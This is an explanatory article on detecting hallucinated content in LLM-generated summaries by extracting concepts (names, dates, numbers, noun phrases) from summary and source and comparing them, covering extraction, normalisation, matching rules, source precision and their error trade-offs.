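# Detecting hallucinated content in LLM summaries by comparing extracted concepts with the source document

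## What does it mean for a summary to contain something its source does not?

People use large language models (LLMs) to summarize news articles, contracts, research papers and medical notes. Some of these summaries contain names, figures or claims that the source document does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to find them is to compare the concepts in the summary with those in the source. A concept is any unit of content that a program can extract from text, such as a person, a date, a quantity, a diagnosis or a noun phrase. If a summary of an annual report contains the figure "$40 million" and the report does not, the comparison reveals the mismatch without anyone having to judge the whole summary. How much a reader can conclude from the mismatch depends first on what counts as support.

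### Why an LLM rewrites the document

An extractive summariser copies the sentences it ranks as important, so every sentence of the summary appears in the source. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, as LLMs normally do. An LLM produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the instruction, the document and the summary so far. The document makes some tokens much more likely than others but does not rule the rest out. The probabilities also depend on what the model learned in training, so the summary can include facts or guesses from outside the document, written in the same style as facts from the document.

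People mostly want a summary to rewrite its source, for example by combining points scattered over ten pages into one sentence or by putting a technical paper in plain words. But rewriting makes the summary harder to check. Most of the correct sentences in an abstractive summary do not occur in the source, so a failed search for the wording proves very little. The reader has to find the passage that bears on the claim, or establish that there is none, and that means reading the document the summary was supposed to save them from reading.

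Fluent writing makes unsupported content harder to notice. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models. Annotators rated the summaries from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent than the human ones but less faithful. The team also gave all five models the text of its own paper, then unpublished, and asked for an abstract. Every abstract contained at least one error. Claude's referred to "Cohen's kappa" where the paper uses Krippendorff's alpha, a different statistic for agreement between annotators, and to eight linguistic metrics where the paper has seven. Gemini's changed the name of a tool from FaStFact to "FactCheck". These errors replace details with others of the same kind, so a reader who does not already know the paper has no reason to question them. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a 2026 paper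 on medical notes, likewise describes modern models as producing plausible but unverifiable content more often than outright fabrication.

Having seen the original does not necessarily protect a reader from a misleading summary. In an experiment reported in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026), participants watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an AI-generated summary of it. Those who read a misleading summary were significantly less likely to remember the event correctly. This is evidence against relying on readers' memory as the safeguard. The result does not apply directly to someone who has the document open, because the source was a video and participants worked from memory.

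### Faithful, hallucinated and true

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) sets out definitions that researchers still use. One of its examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. In the article, Labour's Sadiq Khan is his likely main rival and Boris Johnson is the sitting mayor. Several models of the period summarized the article in one sentence, with mixed success.

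| Term | Meaning | Example from a summary of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The source supports the content, in whatever words | "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" |
| Hallucination | The source does not support the content | Each of the three examples below |
| Extrinsic hallucination | The content adds something absent from the source | "Nigel" as Goldsmith's first name |
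| Intrinsic hallucination | The content misrepresents something present in the source | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" |
| Factual hallucination | The source does not support the content, but it is true of the world | "2016" as the year of the election |

A source can support a summary that uses different words. Maynez and colleagues count paraphrase as faithful, along with anything a reader can infer from the document. A faithful summary can also be false, because faithfulness depends only on whether the source supports it. A summary that repeats the source's mistake is therefore faithful, but silently correcting the mistake would make it unfaithful.

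*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the best-known example of a summary adding true information that its source lacks. The source is a news article on the European migrant crisis in which a "Mr Juncker" addresses the European Parliament. The summary, generated by a model called BART, begins with "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article contains neither the title nor the first name, but both were correct, and they help a reader who does not know who Mr Juncker is.

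A factual hallucination is usually extrinsic, as this one is, but it can also be intrinsic. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions both "Barack Obama" and "the office of the President of the United States" without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" combines the two in a way that the source does not support, but the combination is factually correct.

Researchers disagree about whether true additions are a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept them when they improve the summary, and Cao and colleagues object to treating all hallucinations alike. This seems reasonable for a sports report but is harder to accept for a summary of a patient's record, where the doctor needs to know what the record contains and cannot tell a correct guess from a recorded finding by reading the summary.

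*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses "extrinsic" differently, for content that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality. By that definition, "Jean-Claude" would not be an extrinsic hallucination, since it was his name. A method that uses only the summary and the source can apply the definition of Maynez and colleagues but not Cossio's, because it has no access to reality beyond the document.

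### How often it happens

The early figures, now mainly of historical interest, came from human readers. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators examine one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and counted a summary as hallucinated if all three marked at least one of the same words. For their best model, 64.1% of summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination, and 73.1% contained a hallucination of some kind. The models were trained on the journalists' own opening sentences, 76.9% of which also contained a hallucination of some kind. So the models had partly learned to add information missing from the source by imitating people who knew the background.

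Recent measurements cover far more text and mostly rely on automatic graders. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first text is the source and the second is the summary, a low entailment score suggests a hallucination. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess whether the source supports a summary or a claim. The judge in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), for instance, receives a financial text, a list of key facts from it, the summary, and ten types of error to look for, including swapped entities, wrong numbers and dropped negations.

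Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, published a new leaderboard in late 2025. It gave each model more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, told it to use only the passage, and scored the summaries with its own detector. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3% of summaries. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. Stronger models therefore did not do better, at least as measured by this detector. Vectara's prompt forbids inference, but Maynez and colleagues count inference as faithful, so a summary could break Vectara's rules without hallucinating in their sense.

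A different grader, FaithJudge, gives figures of the same order. This LLM judge, used in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), relies on human-annotated examples of hallucinations. The hallucination rates in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) range from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.94%. Vectara staff also took part in this work, so the agreement is not fully independent.

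The largest measurement from 2026 covers the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) collected 7,491 of these answers in March and April, used an LLM to split them into 98,020 single claims, and had it check each claim against the web pages that the answer cited. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. In 7.0% of cases, no cited page contained the claim, such as the statement that Coachella tickets were on sale through a company called AXS. In 2.7%, a page contradicted the claim, as when an answer described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon and the source described a flyby. The remaining 1.4% had conflicting support. People who re-examined 100 of the verdicts agreed with 98. Some of the unsupported claims may have had support in text that nobody checked, because the study left out cited social media pages and could read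 only the open part of pages behind a paywall. These answers also draw on several pages, whereas an ordinary summary has one source.

The 11.0% can't be compared directly with Vectara's percentages, because Vectara counts summaries that contain a hallucination and the Google study counts individual claims. If each claim has only a 1% chance of being unsupported, and errors are independent, a summary of thirteen claims (about the average for the Google answers) has a 12% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. By that reckoning, the Google answers did considerably worse than the summaries on the leaderboard, averaging more than one unsupported claim each.

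Claim-level scores depend heavily on how strict the grader is. When Liu and colleagues restricted four automatic methods to the source document, the methods found support for only 72% to 80% of the claims in model summaries, depending on the model and the dataset. Human summaries scored between 69% and 85%. The lowest human score came from summaries of research papers for lay readers, whose writers often add correct background, and it recovered once the graders could also consult the web. These scores are useful for comparing writers, but the share of unsupported claims overstates the share that are fabricated. The most defensible estimate for leading models of late 2025 is probably that about one in ten of their summaries of long, difficult documents contains a hallucination.

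### The concept check and its two kinds of error

A concept check extracts the concepts from a summary and from its source, then flags every concept in the summary that it cannot match to one in the source.

The simplest version compares named entities, such as people, places and organisations. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes how any entity that occurs in only one of the two texts counts as either hallucinated or missing. An entity missing from the summary may mean that the summary omits important source content. Omission is a separate fault, which a check that starts from the summary's concepts does not detect.

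One of the old summaries of the Goldsmith article begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The check extracts "UKIP", "Nigel Goldsmith" and "mayor of London", and flags "Nigel Goldsmith" as an unmatched concept because no Nigel appears in the article. The article does mention the office of mayor, and it mentions UKIP because Goldsmith hoped to appeal to the party's supporters. Both concepts therefore pass, even though Goldsmith did not lead UKIP and had not been elected mayor.

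A miss is a hallucination that the check fails to flag, like the UKIP leadership, and a false alarm is faithful content that it flags. For example, the article gives Goldsmith's share of the primary vote as 70%. If a summary had given it as "seven in ten", a check that compares strings of characters would have flagged a faithful paraphrase. The check is right to flag "Jean-Claude" in the Juncker summary because the first name, though accurate, does not appear in the source.

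Two measures keep track of these errors:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all hallucinations

False alarms lower precision and misses lower recall. Either measure is easy to maximise at the expense of the other. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only the most obvious inventions may have perfect precision. *From Tokens to Semantics* favours recall by running its financial judge twice on each summary and accepting a hallucination verdict from either run. The second run can raise recall but not lower it, and any false alarms it produces are added to those of the first.

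Precision, the share of flagged claims that really lack support, also depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 claims, of which 110 lack support, as in the Google sample. It catches 88 of them, for a recall of 80%, and wrongly flags one in ten of the 890 supported claims, which makes 89 false alarms. Its precision is then 88 ÷ 177, or about 50%. If hallucinations become rarer and the detector stays the same, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms.

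Precision in this sense describes the detector's flags, whereas source precision is the share of the summary's concepts that have a match in the source. If 18 of a summary's 20 concepts have a match, its source precision is 90%, whether or not the other two are hallucinations.

The same arithmetic applies to the extraction step. In the Google study, two annotators checked 1,379 claims that the LLM had extracted from 100 answers. They found 24 faulty claims and 273 facts that the LLM had failed to extract, which gives a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 83.2%. A hallucination among those 273 would never have been compared with the source, so even a perfect comparison method would have missed it.

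## How is a concept check built, step by step?

Every concept check follows the same steps. The builder first decides which kinds of concept to look for. The program then extracts those concepts from the summary and the source, rewrites them in a standard form, compares the two sets, and reports the summary concepts that have no match in the source, as a score or a list of flags. No step is complicated, but each involves choices, so two checks with the same description can give very different results for the same summary.

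### A worked example

Suppose that the source is this sentence, written in 2026:

> "Dr. Amara Osei told the Leeds council on 3 March that the clinic treated 412 patients last year and will end its Saturday service."

An LLM summarizes it as follows:

> "Osei told Leeds City Council on March 3 that the clinic, which treated 412 patients in 2025, will end its Saturday services after losing a state grant."

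The summary contains eight concepts.

| Concept in the summary | Counterpart in the source | What the check must do to match them |
|---|---|---|
| clinic | clinic | Compare the strings |
| 412 patients | 412 patients | Compare the strings |
| Osei | Dr. Amara Osei | Ignore the title and first name |
| Leeds City Council | Leeds council | Treat both as names of one body |
| March 3 | 3 March | Put dates in one format |
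| Saturday services | Saturday service | Reduce plurals to singulars |
| 2025 | last year | Work out the year from the date of the source |
| state grant | none | No match is possible |

A check that compares exact strings matches two of the eight concepts (0.25) and raises six flags, five of which are false alarms. Normalisation rewrites different forms of a concept into one standard form before comparison. Normalising names, dates and plurals removes four of the false alarms, so the check matches six concepts (0.75). "2025" still fails because it has no characters in common with "last year". If the check also uses the source's date, 2026, to interpret "last year" as 2025, it matches seven concepts (0.875) and flags only the state grant.

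That last flag is correct, since the source gives no reason for ending the service. All three versions of the check raise it, so the refinements improve only precision, from one correct flag in six to one in two and then one in one. The refinements can also introduce errors, because any rule that lets two wordings match may also match two different things. Some rules also need information from outside the text. For example, the program needs the document's date to resolve "last year". If it uses today's date instead and someone runs it in 2027, "last year" becomes 2026 and the false alarm returns.

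### Choosing and extracting the concepts

The simplest choice is to look only for names. A named-entity recogniser, a program trained on labelled text, marks names and, in most versions, dates and amounts. In the Leeds summary it should find Osei, the council, the date, the year and the number 412. It has no label for "state grant", which is an ordinary noun phrase and not the name of a particular grant, so a check that relies on the recogniser never tests the one hallucination in the summary.

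An experiment in *QAFactEval* (2021) gives an idea of how much the choice of extractor matters. The method extracts pieces of a summary, turns them into questions, and compares the source's answers with those pieces. With short noun phrases it scored 77.5 on SummaC, a benchmark for detecting inconsistent summaries. It scored 75.7 with the longest possible noun phrases and only 66.4 with named entities alone. The named-entity recogniser found three entities per summary on average, while the other extractors found more than ten items, so the entity-only version never checked most of what a summary asserts. *KEA Explain* (2025) criticises an earlier system, FactAlign, for leaving out everything that is not a named entity.

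Recognisers also make mistakes with the names they do cover. *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (2023), which extracts concepts from users' instructions to test whether a model is familiar with them, found the output noisy and often incomplete. It therefore joins adjacent fragments and discards concepts made up of very common words. Joining would fix the output if a recogniser returned "Leeds" and "City Council" separately. Discarding common words saves time, but it is risky in a summary check, because "state" and "grant" are probably both common enough to be discarded and left unchecked.

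A noun-phrase extractor uses grammar to mark each noun together with the words that belong to it, so it does find "a state grant", but it also finds too much. When *Just ClozE!* (2022) combined noun phrases with named entities, using the free software library spaCy to extract both, many of the phrases overlapped with the entities. In such cases, the method keeps the entity and drops the phrase. In the Leeds summary, it would keep "Saturday" and drop "its Saturday services", so a summary that mentioned the clinic's Saturday deliveries instead would pass the check. Keeping both would count a single error twice.

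Keyphrase extractors return the phrases that best represent a text, which suits indexing better than checking. A fabricated detail may be too minor to make the list. A phrase that ranks high in a short summary may also rank low in a long source, which causes a false alarm if the check compares only the two lists. *DelucionQA* (2023) avoided this second problem by using GPT-3.5 to extract an answer's keywords and then looking for them anywhere in the retrieved text. It flagged the answer if too many were missing. The method's macro F1, which combines precision and recall and averages over hallucinated and faithful answers, was still only between 51 and 54 out of 100 on the three parts of the dataset.

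Prompted LLMs are the most flexible extractors, because the prompt can ask for any kind of concept. *Ever* (2023) prompts the model for anything in a sentence that might be hallucinated, such as dates, numbers, jobs and locations. The model then writes a yes/no question about each concept and answers it from the evidence, so *Ever* doesn't need to extract concepts from the source. *ConExion* (2025) uses LLMs to extract keywords and adds a confidence score to each. Models often refuse to give such a score or give a meaningless one, so *ConExion* calculates it as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the phrase. If a phrase has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The score can help to rank the phrases, but a high score shows only that the model was likely to write the phrase, not that the text contains it.

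| Extractor | What it should find in the Leeds summary | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity recogniser | Osei, Leeds City Council, March 3, 412, 2025, Saturday | The clinic, the grant and other things without a proper name |
| Noun-phrase extractor | All eight concepts | Verbs, negations and the connections between concepts |
| Keyphrase extractor | Probably the clinic, the Saturday services and the grant | Minor details, such as the date |
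| Prompted LLM | Whatever the prompt asks for | Varies with the model, the prompt and the run |

Recent designs combine several kinds of concept. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extracts named entities, numbers and noun phrases from an answer, then weights the evidence differently for each. Agreement between values counts most for numbers, while wording and meaning count most for names. Combining several kinds of concept seems the best starting point for a general-purpose check, because the experiment in *QAFactEval* suggests that coverage matters more than a tidy list, and a wrongly flagged noun phrase at least gets reviewed.

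### When the extractor invents content

An LLM extractor generates text just as a summariser does, so it can hallucinate too. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, measured how often this happens in a system that searches the web and writes research reports. An LLM reads the retrieved material and extracts triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object. The team analysed all 6,014 triples from the first round of 100 research tasks and classed 2.4% as anomalous:

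- In 1.48%, the evidence had some bearing on the relation but did not state it directly.
- In 0.65%, or about 39 triples, the evidence contained no basis for the triple.
- In 0.27%, the triple distorted the direction or meaning of the relation. One had media misrepresentation worsening the legal barriers that transgender people face, when the misrepresentation was in fact a result of those barriers.

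A smaller audit supports this. In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to turn articles into graphs of linked facts, then tested whether the graphs supported statements taken from the articles. They inspected by hand 32 triples (subject, relation and object) from successful tests and 32 from failed ones, judging each element separately. They found no invented elements among the 96 from successful tests and 4 among the 96 from failed tests. Far more elements were too general or slightly distorted. Only about 9% of all tests failed, so the overall rate of invention was probably below 1%, though the sample is too small to be sure.

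Both audits start from what the extractor produced, so neither counts what it left out. Omissions by the extractor are probably the bigger problem, as they were in the study of Google's AI answers. The quality of the model running the pipeline also makes a large difference. When Abolhasani and colleagues ran the same pipeline with four models, the graphs supported 75.1% of the test statements with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 83.2% with GPT-4o, 86.7% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 91.4% with GPT-5. Some failures may come from searching the graph rather than building it, but the search method was the same for all four.

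The effect of an extraction error depends on which text it affects:

| | In the summary | In the source |
|---|---|---|
| The extractor invents a concept | Possible false alarm | Possible miss, if a hallucination matches the invention |
| The extractor overlooks a concept | Possible miss | Possible false alarm |

Concepts that the extractor wrongly attributes to the source are the hardest errors to notice, because they can keep unsupported content in the summary from being flagged. For example, an LLM might read the article about "Mr Juncker" and list "Jean-Claude Juncker" among its concepts because it learned the first name in training. The unsupported first name in the summary would then have a match. The risk is greatest when the same model writes the summary and extracts the concepts, since it would add the same missing details both times. A simple safeguard is to have the extractor quote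 the passage behind each concept and an ordinary program search for that passage in the source. Abolhasani and colleagues store such an excerpt with every concept, which let them audit the results by hand.

Splitting text into whole facts is harder than listing concepts. Kriman (2024), in *Measuring Text Summarization Factuality Using Atomic Facts Entailment Metrics*, planned to have an LLM split sources and summaries into small facts, but found this so difficult that he did it by hand, partly because a single fact sometimes has to be pieced together from several sentences. Even with facts extracted by hand, his classifier was right only 52% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5 judging the summaries directly, so the comparison needs more than good extraction to work.

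### Normalising and matching

For basic normalisation, Jia and colleagues put everything in lower case, remove punctuation and articles, and link each pronoun to the most recent entity that is not a pronoun. The pronoun rule takes little compute but is crude. In "Osei wrote to the mayor before she closed the clinic", it would link "she" to the mayor, although "she" more likely refers to Osei.

Normalisation can go further and merge different names for the same thing, but this step has higher error rates than extraction. Abolhasani and colleagues have an LLM propose merges among similar entities, which a program validates and carries out. In a hand audit of 249 of these decisions on three related technical standards, 89.2% were correct. In 4.4% the system had merged distinct entities, and in 6.4% it had wrongly altered an entity's description. In a separate sample of 120 entities, nine still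 had an unmerged duplicate. A wrong merge can hide a hallucination from a concept check, and an unmerged duplicate can cause a false alarm.

After normalisation, the check decides which concepts match. The strictest common rule requires the same text and the same type. *HalluGraph* (2025), a detector for legal documents, applies this rule to normalised text, so "Washington" the person does not match "Washington" the place. Other rules accept partial or approximate matches above some threshold. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system from FlowX.AI that tries an exact match, then a similar string, and then a value near an expected label such as "Total:". The label matters because an invoice may contain the right number in the wrong role. The paper's figures are invented for illustration, so they are not evidence of how accurate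 the matching is.

Matching leaves the set difference C(summary) − C(source), where C is the set of concepts in a text. In the Leeds example, this set contains only the state grant.

### Source precision

The usual way to turn the comparison into a score is source precision:

source precision = |C(summary) ∩ C(source)| ÷ |C(summary)|

The vertical bars mean "the number of concepts in", and ∩ means the concepts that both sets share. For the Leeds summary, the result is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875.

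*Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021) introduced the measure and applied it to named entities. Its version uses spaCy to extract entities only from the summary, then searches the source text for each one, ignoring case. If an entity has several words, finding any one of them is enough, apart from words such as "the", so "Barack Obama" matches a source that only has "Obama". The check covers people, buildings, places, countries and cities, organisations, nationalities and similar groups, and named events. It ignores dates, times and numbers because people write them in too many ways.

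These rules can miss invented details. In the Leeds summary, the check would test only Osei and Leeds City Council, match both, and give the summary a perfect score of 1.0 despite its invented grant. It would also pass "Nigel Goldsmith" in the summary about the London mayoral election, since the article contains "Goldsmith". The research group Webis describes the reverse rule, which matches a partial name in the summary to a longer one in the document. That is safer because shortening a name can't introduce a wrong first name.

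Nan and colleagues first applied the measure to the reference summaries in three news datasets, the human-written examples that models learned to imitate. Source precision was 96.6% for CNN/DailyMail, 90.5% for Newsroom and 79.3% for XSum, the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues also used. XSum's figure is low mostly because its creators removed the first sentence of each article to use as the summary, and the rest of the article does not always repeat the names in that sentence.

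The team then removed every reference sentence with an unmatched entity from the training data, eliminating about a third of the XSum examples, and retrained BART. Source precision for the model's own XSum summaries rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, and their word overlap with the reference summaries hardly changed. One summary from the original model compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with "those in the UK", although the article did not mention the UK. The retrained model's summary of the same article named no country.

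This confirms that training data is one cause of unsupported names. It does not show that hallucinations fell overall, because the team used the same check to select the training data and to score the result, and that check tests only names. There is also little evidence that the check is accurate. Nan and colleagues examined ten XSum reference summaries by hand and found no errors in entity recognition or matching. At about two entities per summary, that is about twenty decisions. If the check got one decision in ten wrong, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no errors in twenty.

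The details of the check can change its results considerably. In *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, Xiao and Carenini (2022) credit Nan and colleagues for the measure and also use spaCy, but they define it as the overlap between entities extracted from both texts. The reference summaries score 80.4% for CNN/DailyMail and 39.9% for XSum. The XSum score is about half the earlier one, probably in part because an entity now fails if the recogniser misses it in the source. Xiao and Carenini also found more entities per summary (2.7 against 2.1 in XSum), which suggests that they kept types such as dates that Nan and colleagues had dropped. After removing examples with unmatched entities from the XSum training data, Nan and colleagues kept 66% of it, while Xiao and Carenini kept 21%.

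A source precision of 80% therefore means very little without a description of the extractor and the matching rule. The score is useful for comparing summaries put through the same check, but there is no general threshold above which a summary is safe.

### The reverse difference

Subtracting the same two sets the other way round, C(source) − C(summary), gives the concepts that occur only in the source and so may be omissions. In the Leeds example, this list is empty after normalisation. If the source had added that patients should go to a hospital in Bradford instead, the list would include "hospital in Bradford", an omission that would matter to patients.

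Most of the concepts in the reverse difference are usually harmless omissions, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. In the CNN/DailyMail news articles that Xiao and Carenini studied, only around 10% of the entities belonged in the summary. In a collection of scientific papers with an average of 157.5 entities each, the share was 1.5%. For a typical paper, the reverse difference would contain about 155 entities, nearly all of them rightly absent from the summary. It can't serve as a list of faults unless a dedicated omission detector decides which concepts are important.

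### From flags to a verdict

Source precision is undefined when the extractor finds no concepts in the summary, because the formula divides zero by zero. Checks that rely on names can run into this problem in practice. For example, after Nan and colleagues retrained BART, its summary of the coffee article was that the desire to drink coffee "may be encoded in our DNA". This summary appears to contain no names of the kinds they count. A program might score it as 1 because nothing failed, or as 0 because nothing passed, but either score would be misleading. *HalluGraph* treats its relation score as undefined when it extracts no relations from the answer, and leaves that score out of the total. This is the better solution, as long as the summary is reported as unchecked rather than as having passed.

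If there are concepts to score, the check has to combine their scores. *FENICE* (2024), a method that uses an entailment model, averages the scores for the parts of a summary. An average suits comparisons between summarisers, but it can hide a single error. With a pass mark of 0.8, the Leeds summary passes at 0.875 even though its reason for the closure is made up. A summary with one fabricated concept out of 20 can still score 0.95.

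The alternative is to score the whole summary by its worst concept. Jia and colleagues calculate a risk score for each entity and give the whole answer the highest score. In their experiments, they use these scores to label training data for a model that then does the checking. Kriman likewise judges a summary by its worst fact. This catches isolated errors, but false alarms accumulate. If a check wrongly flags 2% of faithful concepts, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 33% of faithful summaries that contain 20 concepts. The rule works only when false alarms are very rare or when a person reviews the flags.

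Scores for many summaries can be averaged in two ways. A macro average gives each summary equal weight, and a micro average gives each concept equal weight. Suppose one summary has a single concept, which matches, and another has 20, of which ten match. The macro average is 75%, but the micro average is 11 ÷ 21, or 52%. Nan and colleagues report both, and in their data the two are within a few tenths of a point for source precision. Counting each distinct concept once keeps repetition from distorting the score. If the check counted every mention instead, naming Osei four more times in the Leeds summary would raise its score from 7 ÷ 8 to 11 ÷ 12 without changing the facts.

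The list of flags is more useful for correcting a summary than any of these scores, because a score of 0.875 doesn't show which concept to check. An editor can look up a flag such as "State grant: not found" in seconds.

### Long and badly parsed sources

An LLM extractor usually has to read a long source in pieces. Abolhasani and colleagues divide documents into chunks of 100 to 200 tokens without splitting sentences. The extractor also sees up to four earlier chunks to help it resolve references such as "the clinic", but it may extract concepts only from the current one. The results then need merging, or the same entity will appear under several names. Building the full graph for the three technical standards, 83 pages in all, took 876 LLM calls and 2.8 hours, although this includes sorting the concepts into classes, which a concept check does not need.

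Comparison also becomes slower. *KEA Explain* notes that comparing every triple in an answer with every triple in the source takes a lot of computation. With 20 triples in the summary and 500 in the source, there are 10,000 comparisons to make. Searching the source text directly, as Nan and colleagues do, avoids the extraction and most of this work, but accidental matches are more likely in a long document. "2025" may occur dozens of times in an annual report, so finding it there is little evidence that the clinic treated 412 patients in that year. Recording where each match occurs lets a reader check whether the passage is about the same thing.

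A check can only compare the summary with the text it receives. If a program cuts off the end of a long document, the check wrongly flags every summary concept that came from the missing part. XSum's reference summaries score badly for a similar reason, because the source text lacks each article's first sentence. Converting a PDF to text often loses tables and figures too. Abolhasani and colleagues tested this on part of a technical standard. Their system extracted 214 entities from the text alone and 241 when a vision model also described the figures, tables, diagrams and equations. The descriptions contributed 47 facts, of which 42 were correct on inspection. The other five were errors added to the source, and a hallucination that matched one of them would pass the check.

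Scanning introduces misread characters. If the scanner turns "412" into "472", the check flags a summary that correctly says "412" and passes one that repeats the error. The system that Răduță and colleagues describe grades the text recognition on each page and sends any page below 85% to a stronger vision model before the check begins. Doing this first makes sense, whatever the right threshold is, because a concept check cannot distinguish a fabricated number from one that the scanner misread.

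## How does the check decide that two wordings are the same concept?

Loosening the matching rule reduces false alarms but causes the check to miss more hallucinations. Matching concepts in the Leeds clinic summary required rules for titles, dates and plurals, but LLM summaries also contain synonyms, abbreviations, rounded figures and descriptions in place of names.

Six methods are in common use. Several pairs in this table come from an error analysis in *Measuring Faithfulness of Abstractive Summaries* (Fischer, Remus and Biemann, 2022).

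| Method | Two wordings match if | A pair it can get right | A pair it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | They are identical after normalisation | Separates "ACCESS-ESM1" from "ACCESS-ESM1.5", a different climate model | Separates "GB" from "Great Britain" |
| Partial or fuzzy string match | They share enough words or characters | Matches "Anderson" with "Myles Anderson" | Matches "Niger" with "Nigeria" |
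| Coreference resolution | A model links them as mentions of one thing in the text | Matches "the Group" with the company that published the report | Matches "the firm" with a bank when it means the bank's auditor |
| Knowledge-base linking | Both lead to the same entry in a reference database | Matches "Big Blue" with "IBM" | Matches "ECB", the England and Wales Cricket Board, with "European Central Bank" |
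| Embedding similarity | A model represents them by similar lists of numbers | Matches "optometrist" with "eye specialist" | Matches "4 years" with "7 years" |
| Prompted LLM | An LLM answers that they mean the same | Matches "a number of whales" with "thirty six whales" | Matches "Jean-Claude Juncker" with "Mr Juncker", although the source lacks the first name |

Lin and Zeldes (2025), in *GUM-SAGE*, tested three of these methods on finding the entities in a document that also appear in a one-sentence summary of it. They corrected the answers by hand for 24 test documents, ranging from academic papers to video blogs. Precision is the share of a method's matches that are right, and recall is the share of true matches that it finds.

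| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| String match, exact and partial | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Stanza, a coreference model | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| All three combined | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The matches that string matching found were almost always right, but it missed 61% of the true ones, and each miss could become a false alarm in a concept check. Stanza missed far fewer, but about a quarter of its matches were wrong, and any of those could hide a hallucination. The combination is a small statistical model that uses the three methods' outputs and details such as the entity's type and position in the document. It kept the precision of string matching and the recall of Stanza, so running several methods at once can ease the trade-off between precision and recall.

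These figures probably overstate how well string matching works, because the summary writers had instructions to stay close to the document's wording. They may also overstate the performance of Stanza, whose training data included other texts from the same collection. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current LLM would probably do better.

### Comparing strings

Exact matching suits identifiers where every character matters. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to extract facts from 2,000 papers and link them to a database (*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*). They matched climate model names by string alone because two models can have nearly identical names. The same reasoning applies to product codes and the section numbers of laws.

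Looser rules are useful for ordinary names. *FRaN-X* (2025), which describes a system for labelling the roles of people and organisations in a text, counts two phrases as a match if one is an acronym of the other, if one contains the other and the shorter has at least three characters, if they share at least 67% of their words, or if they overlap in at least 80% of their characters. Between 15% and 25% of the matches came only from these looser rules. However, *FRaN-X* used them to compare the system's output with human labels on the same passage, where an accidental match is less likely than between a summary and a long source.

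In a concept check, such rules can match two phrases that differ in the one word that matters. "Jailed for 4 years" and "jailed for 7 years" share three words out of four, or 75%, so they pass the 67% rule. "412 patients" and "472 patients" agree in 11 of their 12 characters. A changed digit makes up a smaller share of a longer phrase. A sensible precaution is to require all digits to agree before applying any fuzzy rule to the rest of the phrase.

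### Working out what a phrase refers to

String rules fail completely when the source leaves a name out. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage that reports net cash of SEK 27.1 billion without naming its owner. An LLM that turns the passage into triples may supply "The Group" as the subject. Those words do not occur in the passage, but anyone reading a company's annual report would understand that the cash belongs to the group.

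To see how often this happens, the team split Volvo's 2024 annual report into five-sentence passages and had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract triples from each. A strict string search failed to find 65.2% of the subjects and 22.5% of the objects in their source passages. An LLM judge then checked whether the passages contained the missing entities under another wording, which left only 1.6% of subjects and 0.24% of objects unmatched. If the judge was right, the strict search overstated the share of missing subjects about fortyfold.

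Wesslund and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to coreference, because the extractor had replaced pronouns and unstated subjects with explicit names. Financial prose often leaves out who did something, so subjects are affected most. Objects are more often amounts and dates, which the extractor can copy exactly.

The evidence that the judge is accurate is weaker than the drop to 1.6% suggests. A manual audit of the strict search's failures found that the vast majority were false alarms, but the team reviewed only ten of the judge's own decisions, all of which were correct. A judge that is wrong one time in ten would still get all ten right 35% of the time. The judge cleared 63.6% of all subjects, so if one in ten of those decisions were wrong, the true unmatched share would be about 8% instead of 1.6%.

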